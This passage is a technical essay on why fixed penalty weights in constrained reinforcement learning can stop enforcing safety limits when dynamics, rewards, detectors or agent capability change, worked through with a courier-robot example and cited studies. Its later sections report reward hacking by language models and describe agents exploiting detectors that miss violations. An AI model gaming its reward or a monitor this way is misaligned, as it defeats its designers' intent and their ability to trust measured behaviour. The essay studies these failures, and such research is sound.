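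The shield improved safety without changing any policy's parameters. One would expect this if the policies lacked information about the new patients, but it doesn't prove they did, because a shield can block a dangerous action regardless of why the policy proposed it. The shield is also a kind of finite penalty. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15, an amount fixed in advance for each algorithm, from a flagged action's log probability and then rescales the probabilities. Subtracting 5 divides the odds of that action by about 148, so a policy that preferred a dangerous dose by 1,000 to 1 would still choose it most of the time.

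*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) applies shielding to two simulated robots, each with four tasks such as reaching a goal among obstacles. The researchers varied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction between episodes, drawing values from 0.3 to 1.7 in training and from 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 in testing. They also added obstacles in testing. They trained each method for two million steps with three random seeds and a cost limit of zero.

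Their shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead, and keeps those whose predicted distance from danger exceeds a margin for prediction error. Six other algorithms received the true hidden parameters as input, while the shielded policy had to infer them. Outside the training range, two of the six (CPO and Saute) kept cost low but earned less return, and the other four did not reliably balance the two. Kwon and colleagues report that their full method, which combined the shield with a safety term in the training objective, came close to high return and low cost on every task. Its results during training were less consistent. Added to PPO-Lag, it reduced the share of unsafe steps in one circling task from 13.4% to between 2.0% and 4.3%, but in one goal-reaching task the share rose slightly at every setting they tried.

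The safety term has a fixed weight α. Kwon and colleagues prove that, among policies that never violate the constraint, maximising the combined objective is the same as maximising return. This result is weaker than exactness because it holds for every α, including zero, where the objective is return alone and the best policy may well violate the constraint. Like the diabetes study, the experiment measures how fixed parameters generalise. It does not test what would happen if the robots kept training with the same α.

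### Adaptation without new parameters

In the hidden-parameter experiment, the policy's behaviour changes even though its parameters stay fixed. A separate model summarises the current dynamics from recent experience, and the policy takes that summary as an input. Some neural networks adapt without a separate model, by responding to what is in their context window, the recent input they can use. Whether this counts as re-optimisation depends on what the network has learned to compute.

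A network may have learned only which behaviour suits which conditions. It then extrapolates when conditions fall outside its training range, and any violation there is a generalisation failure. But training may also produce a network that uses recent experience to work out which behaviour earns the most reward. If its input includes the penalised reward, such a network could discover that violating the constraint earns more under conditions it never met in training. The penalty would then no longer be exact, even though the parameters had not changed. An experimenter could check for this by changing the penalty in the reward the network receives while keeping its parameters fixed. If the network's behaviour changes in response, the weight still affects it.

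A policy that observes its conditions can also learn to violate the constraint during training. Suppose the courier trains with a linear fine of 3 euros a minute, the bridge is closed in one episode out of five, and the robot knows when. The shortcut earns an extra 2 euros a minute when the bridge is open and 5 when it is closed, so the robot takes it only when the bridge is closed, spending 2 minutes in the zone each time. The average over all episodes is 0.4 minutes, which is within the limit. If the bridge later closes for good, the frozen policy will average 2 minutes. It will be doing what it learned to do with the bridge closed, where the weight was too small, so the violation is not a failure to generalise.

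### The retraining test

Retraining can separate the two failures. An experimenter first runs the frozen policy under the new conditions and measures its cost, then retrains the agent under those conditions with the old weight until it stops improving. If the algorithm normally adjusts its multiplier, the experimenter has to hold the multiplier at its final value from the original training. The experimenter also runs a constrained solver, which enforces the limit directly without the old weight, to search for the best policy within the limit.

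If the frozen policy violates the limit but the retrained one complies, the frozen policy failed to generalise. If the solver finds a compliant policy but the retrained agent still violates the limit, the weight is the most likely cause. If the solver finds no compliant policy, one may not exist. For example, if every route passes through a long hazard zone, no penalty weight can keep the robot within its half-minute limit.

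Before attributing a violation to the weight, the experimenter has to rule out failed optimisation. Let π_p be the policy that retraining produced, with a violation of u, and let π_c be the solver's compliant policy, which incurs no hinge penalty. The experimenter can then compare J_R(π_p) − κu with J_R(π_c). If π_p scores lower, the optimisation has failed, because retraining missed a policy that scores higher on the agent's own objective. If π_p scores higher, the penalty κu is smaller than the gain in J_R from violating the constraint rather than following the best compliant policy the solver found.

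With the bridge closed, the retrained courier earns 14 euros and exceeds the limit by 1.5 minutes, so its penalised return is 14 − 3 × 1.5 = 9.5. The best compliant policy earns 6.5, so the robot has optimised correctly and the weight is too small. These figures give an estimated threshold of (14 − 6.5)/1.5 = 5 euros a minute.

A weak solver can make an adequate weight look too small. In the original city, where the threshold is 2, an agent with a weight of 2.3 might get stuck taking the shortcut every time. Its penalised return would be 14 − 2.3 × 1.5 = 10.55. The best compliant policy earns 11, so the optimisation is at fault. But if the solver had found only the policy that always takes the safe route, which earns 10, the weight would have seemed too small. Running the solver several times and keeping the best compliant result makes this mistake less likely.

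The experimenter can also start the penalised training from that compliant policy. If the agent keeps that policy, the earlier run probably just failed to find it. If the agent moves to a violating policy with a higher penalised return, there is much stronger evidence that the weight is at fault. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took a similar precaution when comparing methods for controlling a quadrotor drone. It started the penalty-based agents from a policy that could already follow the reference path, so that poor early exploration would not put them at a disadvantage.

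That comparison also included two very different penalties, 1 and 1,000 for each step outside the safe region. Trying several weights also helps in the retraining test. If the violation disappears once the weight passes the estimated threshold, the old weight was probably the cause. If it persists at every weight, the more likely causes are the optimiser or a network too limited to represent a good compliant policy. But very large weights can give misleading results because they magnify the approximation error in each policy update.

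To test the diabetes policies, one would retrain them on each unseen patient with the old multiplier and run an algorithm such as CPO for comparison. Kwon and colleagues note that ethical constraints rule out trial-and-error retraining on real patients, but a simulator allows it. Since reward and cost are largely aligned in their benchmark, the retrained policies would probably recover most of the lost time in range. If neither the retrained policy nor CPO recovered it for a particular patient, the more likely explanation would be that the patient is hard to control.

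## How changes in dynamics, tasks and limits move the threshold

If a retrained agent breaks its limit because the old weight has become too small, the change in conditions must have raised the threshold. Let E stand for everything that defines the constrained problem: the dynamics, the rewards, the costs, the limit and the policies the agent can carry out. The threshold is then a function of E,

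κ*(E) = sup over u > 0 of (v_E(u) − v_E(0))/u,

where v_E(u) is the best expected return in E when the agent may exceed the limit by u. The designer picks κ once, for the training conditions, and it stays exact only where κ*(E) is smaller.

The formula depends on the difference between v_E(u) and v_E(0), so a change tends to raise the threshold if it is worth more to an agent that breaks the limit than to one that keeps it. A bonus of 5 euros on every delivery, whatever the route, adds the same amount to both values and does not change the threshold.

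For the courier, the formula becomes very simple. Suppose the safe route earns r₀ euros and avoids the hazard zones, while shortcut i earns rᵢ euros for cᵢ minutes in them. If the limit is too tight for the robot to take the most profitable shortcut every time, then

κ* = the largest value of (rᵢ − r₀)/cᵢ among the shortcuts,

or zero if no shortcut earns more than the safe route. In training this was (14 − 10)/2 = 2, and the operator chose a weight of 3. The threshold can therefore rise by half before the weight becomes too small.

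### Shortcuts and safe routes

The table applies the formula to several changes. In each case the robot retrains with a hinge penalty of weight 3 and a limit of 0.5 minutes. The fourth column gives the robot's penalised return if it takes the most profitable shortcut on every delivery.

| Conditions | Threshold κ* | Best return within the limit | Penalised return, shortcut every time | Average minutes after retraining |
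|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 2 | 11 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut B opens (18 euros, 2 minutes) | 4 | 12 | 13.5 | 2 |
| Safe route earns 7 euros instead of 10 | 3.5 | 8.75 | 9.5 | 2 |
| Shortcut A costs 1 minute instead of 2 | 4 | 12 | 12.5 | 1 |
| All rewards double | 4 | 22 | 23.5 | 2 |
| B opens and the safe route earns 15 euros | 1.5 | 15.75 | 13.5 | 0.5 |

The most obvious kind of change is a new opportunity, such as shortcut B. A robot that keeps to the limit can use B on a quarter of its deliveries, which raises its best return from 11 to 12 euros. A robot that ignores the limit can use B every time and earn 18 euros instead of 14. The fine for doing so is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 euros, which leaves 13.5. This is more than the 12 euros it could earn within the limit, so the retrained robot always takes B and spends four times the permitted time in the hazard zone.

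The threshold can also rise when nothing new becomes available, as it did when the bridge closed, so an engineer who checked only for new shortcuts would miss the increase. For every euro less that the safe route earns, the threshold rises by half a euro per minute. It reaches the robot's weight when the safe route earns 8 euros.

Making a shortcut safer can also make it too attractive. Suppose the city fences off part of the building site, so that each trip through it includes 1 minute in the hazard zone. A frozen robot would now average a quarter of a minute, half the limit. But the robot still gains 4 euros per trip and pays the fine on fewer minutes, so after retraining it takes the shortcut every time. Its average rises to 1 minute, twice what it was before the fencing.

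A weight that still enforces its constraint after either of two changes may fail when both happen. If the safe route earns 9 euros, the threshold is 2.5. If instead shortcut A uses 1.5 minutes, the threshold is about 2.67. If both happen, the robot gains 5 euros for 1.5 minutes, and the threshold is about 3.33. A weight of 3 is above the threshold after either change alone but below it after both, so tests that change one condition at a time would miss this failure.

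Improving the safe route lowers the threshold. If the safe route earns 15 euros, shortcut A is no longer worth taking, and B gains only 3 euros for 2 minutes. The threshold is then 1.5, below its value in training, even though B would have made the weight too low in the original city. An operator who discovers B there could therefore pay a bonus of just over 2 euros on each safe delivery instead of raising the fine, which would bring the threshold back below 3.

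### The scale of the reward

If every reward doubles, the safe route and the shortcut still take the same time, and the shortcut still earns 1.4 times as much as the safe route. But the extra income from the shortcut rises from 4 euros to 8, while the fine for each minute stays at 3. The weight is an exchange rate between reward and cost, so a designer who changes the unit of either has to convert the weight too. Here a weight of 6 would restore the original margin of 1.5.

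Many training programs rescale rewards automatically, which can change the effective weight without anyone editing it. Suppose first that the program subtracts the fine from the income and then divides the result by its standard deviation. This scales the income and the fine by the same factor, so the effective weight is still 3 euros a minute, and doubling the rewards still defeats it.

Other programs divide the return R and the cost C by their own standard deviations, σ_R and σ_C, before they apply the weight. The robot then maximises R/σ_R − κ·C/σ_C above the limit. Multiplying this by σ_R, which does not alter the robot's preferences, gives

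R − κ·(σ_R/σ_C)·C.

The effective weight is therefore κ·σ_R/σ_C. When rewards double, σ_R doubles, and so does the effective weight, which keeps the margin unchanged. This works only if the program measures the spreads σ_R and σ_C again under the new conditions. If it keeps their training values, the effective weight stays the same in euros while the threshold doubles.

With only two routes, separate normalisation seems to solve the problem completely. Return and cost vary only with the route the robot takes, so σ_R/σ_C equals the difference in income divided by the difference in minutes. This ratio is the threshold itself, which is 4/2 = 2 in the training city. Any normalised weight above 1 is therefore exact, whatever the two routes pay.

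But income usually varies for other reasons too. Suppose customers' tips have a standard deviation of 3 euros and do not depend on the route. When the robot takes shortcut A on a quarter of its deliveries, σ_R is about 3.46 and σ_C is 0.87, so their ratio is 4. A normalised weight of 0.75 is then equivalent to 3 euros a minute, which is enough. If customers later start to give identical tips, the ratio falls to 2 and the effective weight to 1.5, below the threshold of 2, so the constraint fails even though the routes and hazards have not changed.

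Researchers disagree about which kind of normalisation is better. Much of the discussion concerns group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method for fine-tuning large models that compares several attempts at the same task and divides each score by the group's standard deviation. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) criticise the common practice of adding up reward and weighted costs before normalising. When each component is measured in units of its own standard deviation, this practice multiplies the weight on a cost by σ_C/σ_S, where σ_C is the standard deviation of that cost and σ_S is the standard deviation of the combined score. Because σ_S depends on every weight, raising one weight also changes the effective weights on the reward and the other costs.

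Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise each component before combining them. They report more stable training and better adherence to the limits in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training robot controllers inside a learned simulator, also normalises reward and cost separately.

*Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) raises the opposite objection. Its main proposition is that combining the terms before normalising them preserves the constraint's coefficient relative to the objectives, while normalising them separately replaces the designer's weights with weights that vary with the policy and the time step. Separate normalisation also changes the scale between objectives and constraint, so an objective with a large spread, such as the courier's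 tips, opposes the cost term more weakly.

This second objection matters more for a fixed weight. The exactness threshold is a ratio of original reward to original cost, and only combining reward and cost first preserves the designer's ratio. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not preserve the original objective exactly. But they keep adjusting their multipliers during training, so they can correct drift in the effective weight, which a designer who fixes the weight cannot do.

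### Tighter limits

The operator can also move the threshold by changing the limit. Suppose the robot has three routes. The first avoids the hazard zones and earns 10 euros, the second spends 0.5 minutes in them and earns 12 euros, and the third spends 2 minutes in them and earns 14 euros.

With a limit of 1 minute, the best compliant policy uses the 12-euro route for two-thirds of deliveries and the 14-euro route for the rest. The robot could spend more time in the zones only by replacing more 12-euro trips with 14-euro ones. Each replacement earns 2 euros more and adds 1.5 minutes in the zones, so the threshold is about 1.33 euros per minute. A weight of 3 is more than twice what is needed.

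With a limit of 0.25 minutes, the best compliant policy divides its deliveries equally between the safe route and the 12-euro route, and earns 11 euros. Switching from the safe route to the 12-euro route now earns 2 more euros for half a minute in the zones, so the threshold is 4. A robot with a weight of 3 takes the 12-euro route every time, for a penalised return of 12 − 3 × 0.25 = 11.25. It spends half a minute in the zones, twice the new limit. It doesn't spend longer there because each further minute still earns only 1.33 euros, less than the penalty of 3.

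Because v is concave, its slope is at least as large at a tighter limit as at a looser one. Tightening the limit therefore either raises the threshold or leaves it unchanged. In this example, the threshold stays at 1.33 as the limit falls from 1 minute to 0.5, then jumps to 4 once the limit falls below 0.5.

With a linear penalty, tightening the limit alone does not change the robot's behavior, because the limit does not appear in J_R − κ·J_C. A robot with a weight of 3 uses the 12-euro route every time, whether the operator permits 1 minute or 0.25 minutes. The operator has to raise the weight above 4 to reduce J_C any further.

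### Violations the detector misses

So far the robot's fine has depended on the actual minutes it spends in the zones. In practice a detector measures this time, and the robot is fined only for the minutes the detector registers. Suppose the detector registers a share m of the time on shortcut A. Each trip then registers as 2m minutes, and the robot gains 4/(2m) = 2/m euros per registered minute. The threshold rises as m falls, and exceeds 3 when m is below 2/3.

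At m = 0.5, a trip through A again seems to take 1 minute, so the robot faces the same choice as when the city halved the time in the hazard zone. It takes the shortcut every time. The detector registers an average of 1 minute, but the true average is 2 minutes.

A larger weight would solve only part of this problem. With a weight above 4, the robot would keep the registered average at 0.5 minutes by taking the shortcut on half its deliveries, but the true average would be 1 minute. More generally, an exact weight enforces the limit only on registered cost, so the true cost is 0.5/m as long as the limit still restricts the robot. If m is 0.25 or less, the robot can take the shortcut every time without its registered average exceeding the limit, so no weight has any effect.

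The detector may also work better on some routes than on others. The threshold is then the largest value of (rᵢ − r₀)/(mᵢcᵢ), where mᵢ is the share of the cost that the detector registers on route i. For example, an unlit alley might earn 12 euros and take 2 minutes in a hazard zone, with the detector registering only 30% of that time. The robot actually gains 1 euro a minute in the alley, half as much as on shortcut A. But it gains 3.33 euros per registered minute, so a weight of 3 is too small, and the retrained robot would use the alley on every delivery. A designer who calculated the weight from the actual gains would have considered the alley harmless.

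### When no policy complies

If the safe route closes and only shortcut A remains, every delivery spends 2 minutes in the hazard zone and exceeds the limit by 1.5 minutes. A higher fine therefore lowers the robot's penalised return without changing its behaviour. Because no delivery can meet the limit, there is no best return within it, and the threshold is infinite by convention.

*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on motion planning for autonomous cars, uses this relation to measure danger. It trains a network to estimate a multiplier for each state. A multiplier of zero means the constraint is inactive, a finite positive one means the car is on the boundary of safety, and an infinite one means the constraint is infeasible. In numerical work, a multiplier counts as infinite once it passes a preset value, so a state where the car can comply only with a large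 loss in performance may look the same as one where it can't comply at all.

The courier's task remains feasible after the road closes if the robot can refuse a delivery and earn nothing, because refusing satisfies the constraint. The threshold is then 14/2 = 7, which is what the formula gives as the income from the safe route falls to zero. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, note that a robot with a limit on motor torque can similarly satisfy it by applying no torque. Such an option makes the problem feasible, but the finite weight that enforces the limit may have to be large, because the agent must give up the whole task to comply.

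The weight can still matter when no policy can meet the limit. Suppose the safe route stays open but now passes a small building site for 0.6 minutes. Even a robot that always takes it exceeds the limit by 0.1 minutes. At a weight of 3, the safe route's penalised return is 10 − 0.3 = 9.7 euros, compared with 9.5 for shortcut A, so the robot stays on the safe route and keeps the violation as small as possible. At a weight of 2, the safe route's penalised return is 9.8 euros and the shortcut's is 11, so the robot takes the shortcut every time.

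### How much the best multiplier differs between tasks

These invented examples show that the threshold can move a long way, but not how far it moves in practice. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) made the most direct measurements in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with many fixed multipliers and plotted the final return and cost against the multiplier. The best multiplier, λ*, is the one at which the cost curve crosses the limit.

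An extended version of the study covers eight simulated tasks, four in which a robot has to navigate safely and four in which it has to move within a speed limit. For each task, Spoor and colleagues trained 25 models with different multipliers, each for 35 million steps with ten random seeds. They report λ* at two cost limits, 25 and 10 for the navigation tasks and 400 and 25 for the speed tasks.

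| Task | λ* at the looser limit | λ* at the tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circle (navigation) | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Goal (navigation) | 2.31 | 4.67 |
| Button (navigation) | 4.33 | 7.95 |
| Push (navigation) | 0.73 | 2.24 |
| Hopper (speed) | 0.07 | 1.11 |
| Walker2d (speed) | 0.53 | 1.19 |
| HalfCheetah (speed) | 0.79 | 1.70 |
| Ant (speed) | 0.61 | 1.28 |

At the same limit of 25, the best multiplier for Button is about six times that for Push. Difficulty does not explain the differences, because in the original four-task study λ* rose with task complexity but then dropped for Push, which Spoor and colleagues describe as the most complex task.

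Every task has a higher λ* at the tighter limit, as the theory predicts. This is only weak evidence for the theory, because λ* must rise whenever the cost curve falls steadily with the multiplier. The size of the increase is more informative. In seven of the eight tasks, λ* rose by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1. The factor for Hopper is about 16, but its λ* at the looser limit, 0.07, is below the range of multipliers reported for the extended study (roughly 0.1 to 10), so the estimate deserves little trust.

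The experiments rescale the policy gradient to make the multiplier less dependent on the scale of the reward, so these multipliers are not in the original units of reward and cost. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) introduced a method for this purpose. Returns run into the thousands in the speed tasks and mostly stay in the tens in the navigation tasks, yet the best multipliers for the two groups are similar in size. The sixfold difference remains after this correction for scale, and a designer who used raw rewards might find a larger one.

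The estimates are also noisy. When Spoor and colleagues trained agents on Circle with the λ* for a limit of 25, the average cost was only 4.75. A fixed multiplier penalises cost linearly, and near the threshold a small error in the multiplier can change the best policy a lot, so λ* is hard to locate precisely. One of the curves of return against cost also becomes steeper again at high costs, which cannot happen if the agent can choose any policy and optimises perfectly. This steepening probably reflects imperfect training or the smoothing of noisy results.

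Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need, since individual runs often exceed the limit. With a fixed weight, a stricter limit would also require a larger weight. In the Goal task, for example, a weight of 3 is above the estimated threshold at a limit of 25 but well below the estimate at a limit of 10.

In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) leave a trained network unchanged and make actions with a high predicted cost less likely, by an amount that depends on a multiplier. They set the multiplier's upper bound in advance, separately for each of their five environments, by applying a fixed rule to training tasks. These bounds are not exactness thresholds, because the multiplier acts on action probabilities instead of on a reward. But setting them separately suggests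 that no single penalty scale suits every environment.

### The same weight on several tasks

A difference between multipliers implies that a reused weight may fail, but observing such a failure requires training agents with the same weight under different conditions. Tessler and colleagues did this with six simulated robots. They rewarded each robot for its task and limited its average motor torque to 25% of the maximum. They trained each one from scratch with several fixed weights, and with their own method, RCPO, which adjusts the weight during training. The table gives average torque, followed by reward.

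| Robot | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 24.0%, 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364.1 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,610.7 | 15.7%, 865.9 | 26.0%, 1,138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | 28.5%, 1,151.8 | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,989.5 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547.1 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313.1 | 16.6%, 1,012.2 | 15.2%, 1,031.5 |

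A penalty weight of 0.1 kept four robots within the limit but left Swimmer and Humanoid above it. On HalfCheetah, the same weight was so strict that the robot earned no reward. The two violations suggest that a weight that suits one task can be too small for another, but they need closer examination.

Swimmer's violation is almost certainly an optimisation failure. The policy trained with a weight of 0.1 used more torque and earned less reward than the RCPO policy, so the RCPO policy would score higher on the penalised objective at any weight, but training did not find it. A weight of 100 reduced Swimmer's torque to 2.4%, but the reward was only 11.7.

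Humanoid is a better candidate. At a weight of 0.1, it exceeded the limit and earned nearly twice as much reward as the RCPO policy, as expected when the weight is too small. But it also earned nearly twice as much as the Humanoid trained with no penalty, and a perfect optimiser could never earn more reward with a penalty than without one. At a weight of 100, Humanoid still used 30.5% torque and earned only 119.4, again worse than RCPO on both counts. Training was too unreliable to conclude with confidence that 0.1 was below Humanoid's threshold.

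Tessler and colleagues conclude that tasks in which the agent earns more reward require a larger weight. The example of doubled rewards supports this if everything else is equal, but their results do not show a clear pattern. A weight of 0.1 was enough for HalfCheetah and Hopper, even though they earned far more reward without a penalty than Swimmer and Humanoid did. The threshold depends on how much reward the agent gains from additional cost at the limit, and a robot may earn a lot of reward without needing much torque.

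Fixed weights also transferred badly in other experiments. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) compared several weights on five simulated robots with a torque limit and found none that worked well for all of them. Weights of 0.1 or less often led to high reward and large violations, while weights of 1, 10 and 100 usually reduced both.

*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) varied the agent's target speed across tasks. No single weight performed well across target speeds, and agents with a fixed weight generally went too fast and incurred higher penalties. This is closer to a change a robot might face in use, since an operator could easily ask for a new speed without revising the penalty.

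The usable range of weights can be narrow even within a single task. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced the CPO algorithm, tested fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for moving in a circle. A weight of 1 led to very large constraint costs, while with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. If a designer had chosen a weight between these two, a modest rise in the threshold might have made it too small to enforce the constraint.

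All these experiments used a newly trained agent for each task or weight. None started with an agent whose weight was exact in training, changed its conditions so that the threshold rose, and let the agent keep optimising under the old weight. Coursey and colleagues came closer, but removing a robot's legs probably did not raise the threshold. No published experiment appears to have measured the threshold before and after a change and compared both values with a fixed weight.

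The multipliers from Spoor and colleagues would allow a fairly simple version of such a test. An experimenter could train an agent on the Goal task with a limit of 25 and a hinge penalty of weight 3, about 1.3 times the estimated threshold, then lower the limit to 10 and continue training with the same weight and reward scaling. The best multiplier is 2.31 at a cost of 25 and 4.67 at a cost of 10, so with a weight of 3 the agent's average cost should settle between the two limits. If it fell to 10 instead, either the estimates or the account of the threshold would be wrong.

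## How a more capable agent moves the threshold

The threshold can change even if the city, the rewards and the limit stay the same, because it also depends on what the agent can do. Let Π be the set of policies the agent can find and carry out. A larger network, finer controls, better sensors or a longer training run can each add policies to Π. Π can also grow without training, for example when a route planner moves to a faster computer and searches more routes.

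If Π grows and loses nothing, the best return at each violation u stays the same or rises, because the agent can still use its old policies. This includes the best compliant return, v(0). Let g(u) be the amount by which v(u) rises. The gain per unit of violation then changes as follows:

new gain per unit = old gain per unit + (g(u) − g(0))/u.

As with changes to the city, the threshold tends to rise if new skill adds more to the earnings of violating policies than to those of compliant ones, and to fall if it adds more to those of compliant ones. Because the formula divides by u, a policy that violates the limit slightly can change the threshold a lot. If the courier learned a policy that earned half a euro more than its best compliant one and exceeded the limit by six seconds, the threshold would be at least 5 euros a minute.

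### A shortcut that takes skill

Suppose the courier's city has always had another shortcut, through a half-finished tunnel. A delivery through the tunnel pays 20 euros if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and either way the robot spends 2 minutes in a hazard zone. If the robot succeeds with probability q, it earns 20q euros on average, compared with 10 on the safe route, so the tunnel gains (20q − 10)/2, or 10q − 5, euros per minute in the hazard zone. Shortcut A is still available and gains 2 euros a minute, so the threshold is the larger of 2 and 10q − 5. The table assumes a hinge penalty of weight 3 and the usual limit of 0.5 minutes.

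| Success rate q | Threshold κ* | Best return within the limit | Penalised return, tunnel every time | Average minutes after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 11 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0.5 to 2 (tie) |
| 0.9 | 4 | 12 | 13.5 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 2 |

As q rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the best compliant return rises by 1 euro, because a compliant robot can use the tunnel on only a quarter of its deliveries. A robot that ignores the limit can use it every time, so its best return rises by 4 euros, from 14 to 18. Dividing the 3-euro difference by the violation of 1.5 minutes gives 2 euros per minute, so the threshold rises from 2 to 4 euros per minute.

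An engineer who tested the weight of 3 on a robot with a success rate of 0.6 would correctly find that it was exact, with a margin of 1.5. But that result would hold only for the robot's ability at the time of the test. With more practice in the same city, the robot would reach a success rate at which it would earn more reward by using the tunnel on every delivery, even with the same weight.

### Skill at compliant work

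Practice can also make the safe route more profitable. If a robot with a success rate of 0.9 learned to earn 12 euros instead of 10 on the safe route, the tunnel's gain would fall from 4 euros a minute to 3.

When an agent improves by the same percentage on every route, the effect is the same as scaling up every reward while leaving the fine unchanged. In the city without the tunnel, a robot that learns to carry 50% more parcels therefore raises the threshold from 2 to 3, making it equal to the penalty weight.

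A less able agent can have a higher threshold than a more able one. Suppose a beginner often gets lost on the safe route and earns only 4 euros there, but can follow shortcut A without trouble. Its threshold is 5, as it was when the bridge closed, so a weight of 3 is too small until it learns the safe route. A weight calculated for a perfectly skilled robot might therefore fail to restrain the same robot earlier in training. Some designers change the penalties as training proceeds, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) does for language models.

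A weak agent may also be unable to comply, which makes its threshold infinite. Girgis and colleagues allowed for this when they fine-tuned models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They required every model to give its answer in the correct format, and as a valid integer, 99% of the time. But they set other limits separately for each size, because a limit too demanding for a model's ability leaves no feasible policy. When a model becomes able to meet a limit, its threshold falls from infinity to a finite value.

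### Larger networks and misweighted rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the most systematic of the early experiments on capability and faulty rewards. The experiments used four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, choosing pandemic policy, managing blood glucose and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task, the researchers defined a true reward and one or more proxies, which differ from the true reward in some way. They then trained agents on a proxy and measured how much true reward the agents earned.

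Pan and colleagues varied capability by changing the size of the network, how precisely the agent could choose its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of training. Each change affects Π differently. A larger network can represent more policies, finer actions let the agent carry out more of them, clearer observations let it respond to more situations, and longer training lets it find policies it would otherwise miss.

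With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned less true reward. In four of those five, true reward fell abruptly at some level of capability, along with a qualitative change in behaviour. The courier's behaviour changes just as abruptly when q passes 0.8, because one policy overtakes another.

Only four of the nine proxies had the right terms with the wrong weights. They underpenalized vehicles' acceleration, lane changes, the health costs of the pandemic and unsteady movement in Riverraid. Of these, only the lane-change proxy led to a fall in true reward, and the fall was abrupt. The other five measured the wrong thing, such as traffic speed instead of commuting time, or measured the right thing on only part of the road. A larger weight would not correct either mistake, so most of the falls in true reward are not evidence about penalty weights.

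A misweighted reward is like a linear penalty with too small a weight, except that the reward has no cost limit. Suppose the true reward is R − wC, where R is the return and C the cost, and the proxy is R − κC, with κ smaller than w. A more capable agent finds a new policy that adds r to the return and c to the cost. The agent prefers that policy if r/c is greater than κ, but switching to it lowers the true reward only if r/c is also less than w.

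Suppose each minute in a hazard zone does 4 euros of harm, and the courier robot pays a linear fine of 3 euros a minute. At a success rate of 0.85, the tunnel gains 3.5 euros a minute, which is more than the fine, so the robot uses it and each trip loses 1 euro of true reward. At a success rate of 0.95, the tunnel gains 4.5 euros a minute, and each trip adds 1 euro of true reward. In both cases, the robot spends 2 minutes per delivery in the hazard zone and would break a limit of 0.5 minutes.

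A fixed weight therefore may not have kept the unwanted behaviour steady even for the three misweighted proxies where true reward did not fall, because more capable agents may have caused more of that behaviour and earned enough reward to compensate. The lane-change result is better evidence, since it is what one would expect if a weight restrained weaker agents but not stronger ones. Pan and colleagues did not estimate how much reward each extra lane change brought at different levels of capability, so they could not say whether a threshold had moved past the weight.

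### Model size under a fixed reward

More recent experiments have applied the same training to language models of different sizes. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward scored only the structure of a response and strongly favoured refusal. A much larger model then judged which responses exploited the reward without doing the task properly, a behaviour known as reward hacking.

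The rate of reward hacking fell as model size increased, from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion. Even so, the judge rated 54.9% of the largest model's responses as worse than the responses that model gave before reinforcement learning.

Something other than skill at the honest task probably explains much of the decline with model size. Greater skill could make v(0) rise faster than v(u), but the simplest reward gave no credit for accuracy, so better answers could not have made honest work score higher. When Yao and colleagues added a reward for matching reference answers, the rate fell by a similar proportion, from 25.5% in the smallest model to 11.9% in the largest. Larger models may, for example, have had better habits before reinforcement learning began.

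A stress test in the same paper shows that a larger model does not necessarily optimise its reward more completely, so model size is not interchangeable with capability in the sense of a larger Π. The researchers gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and subtracted 1 point for anything else. A perfect optimiser of any size would always give that phrase. But with the training algorithm DAPO, the rate of reward hacking fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion, while with another algorithm, RLOO, it stayed at 67–68%. Because the rewards were identical, these differences reflect how training changed the models, not the size of the reward for hacking.

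Other experiments on model size give different results. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical tasks, using a weak automatic grader. A stronger panel checked the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit, and the share it rejected rose by about 25 percentage points during training at all three sizes. In a coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that hacking became visible only above a certain size, with a rate of 0.48 at 7 billion parameters and 0.65 at 14 billion.

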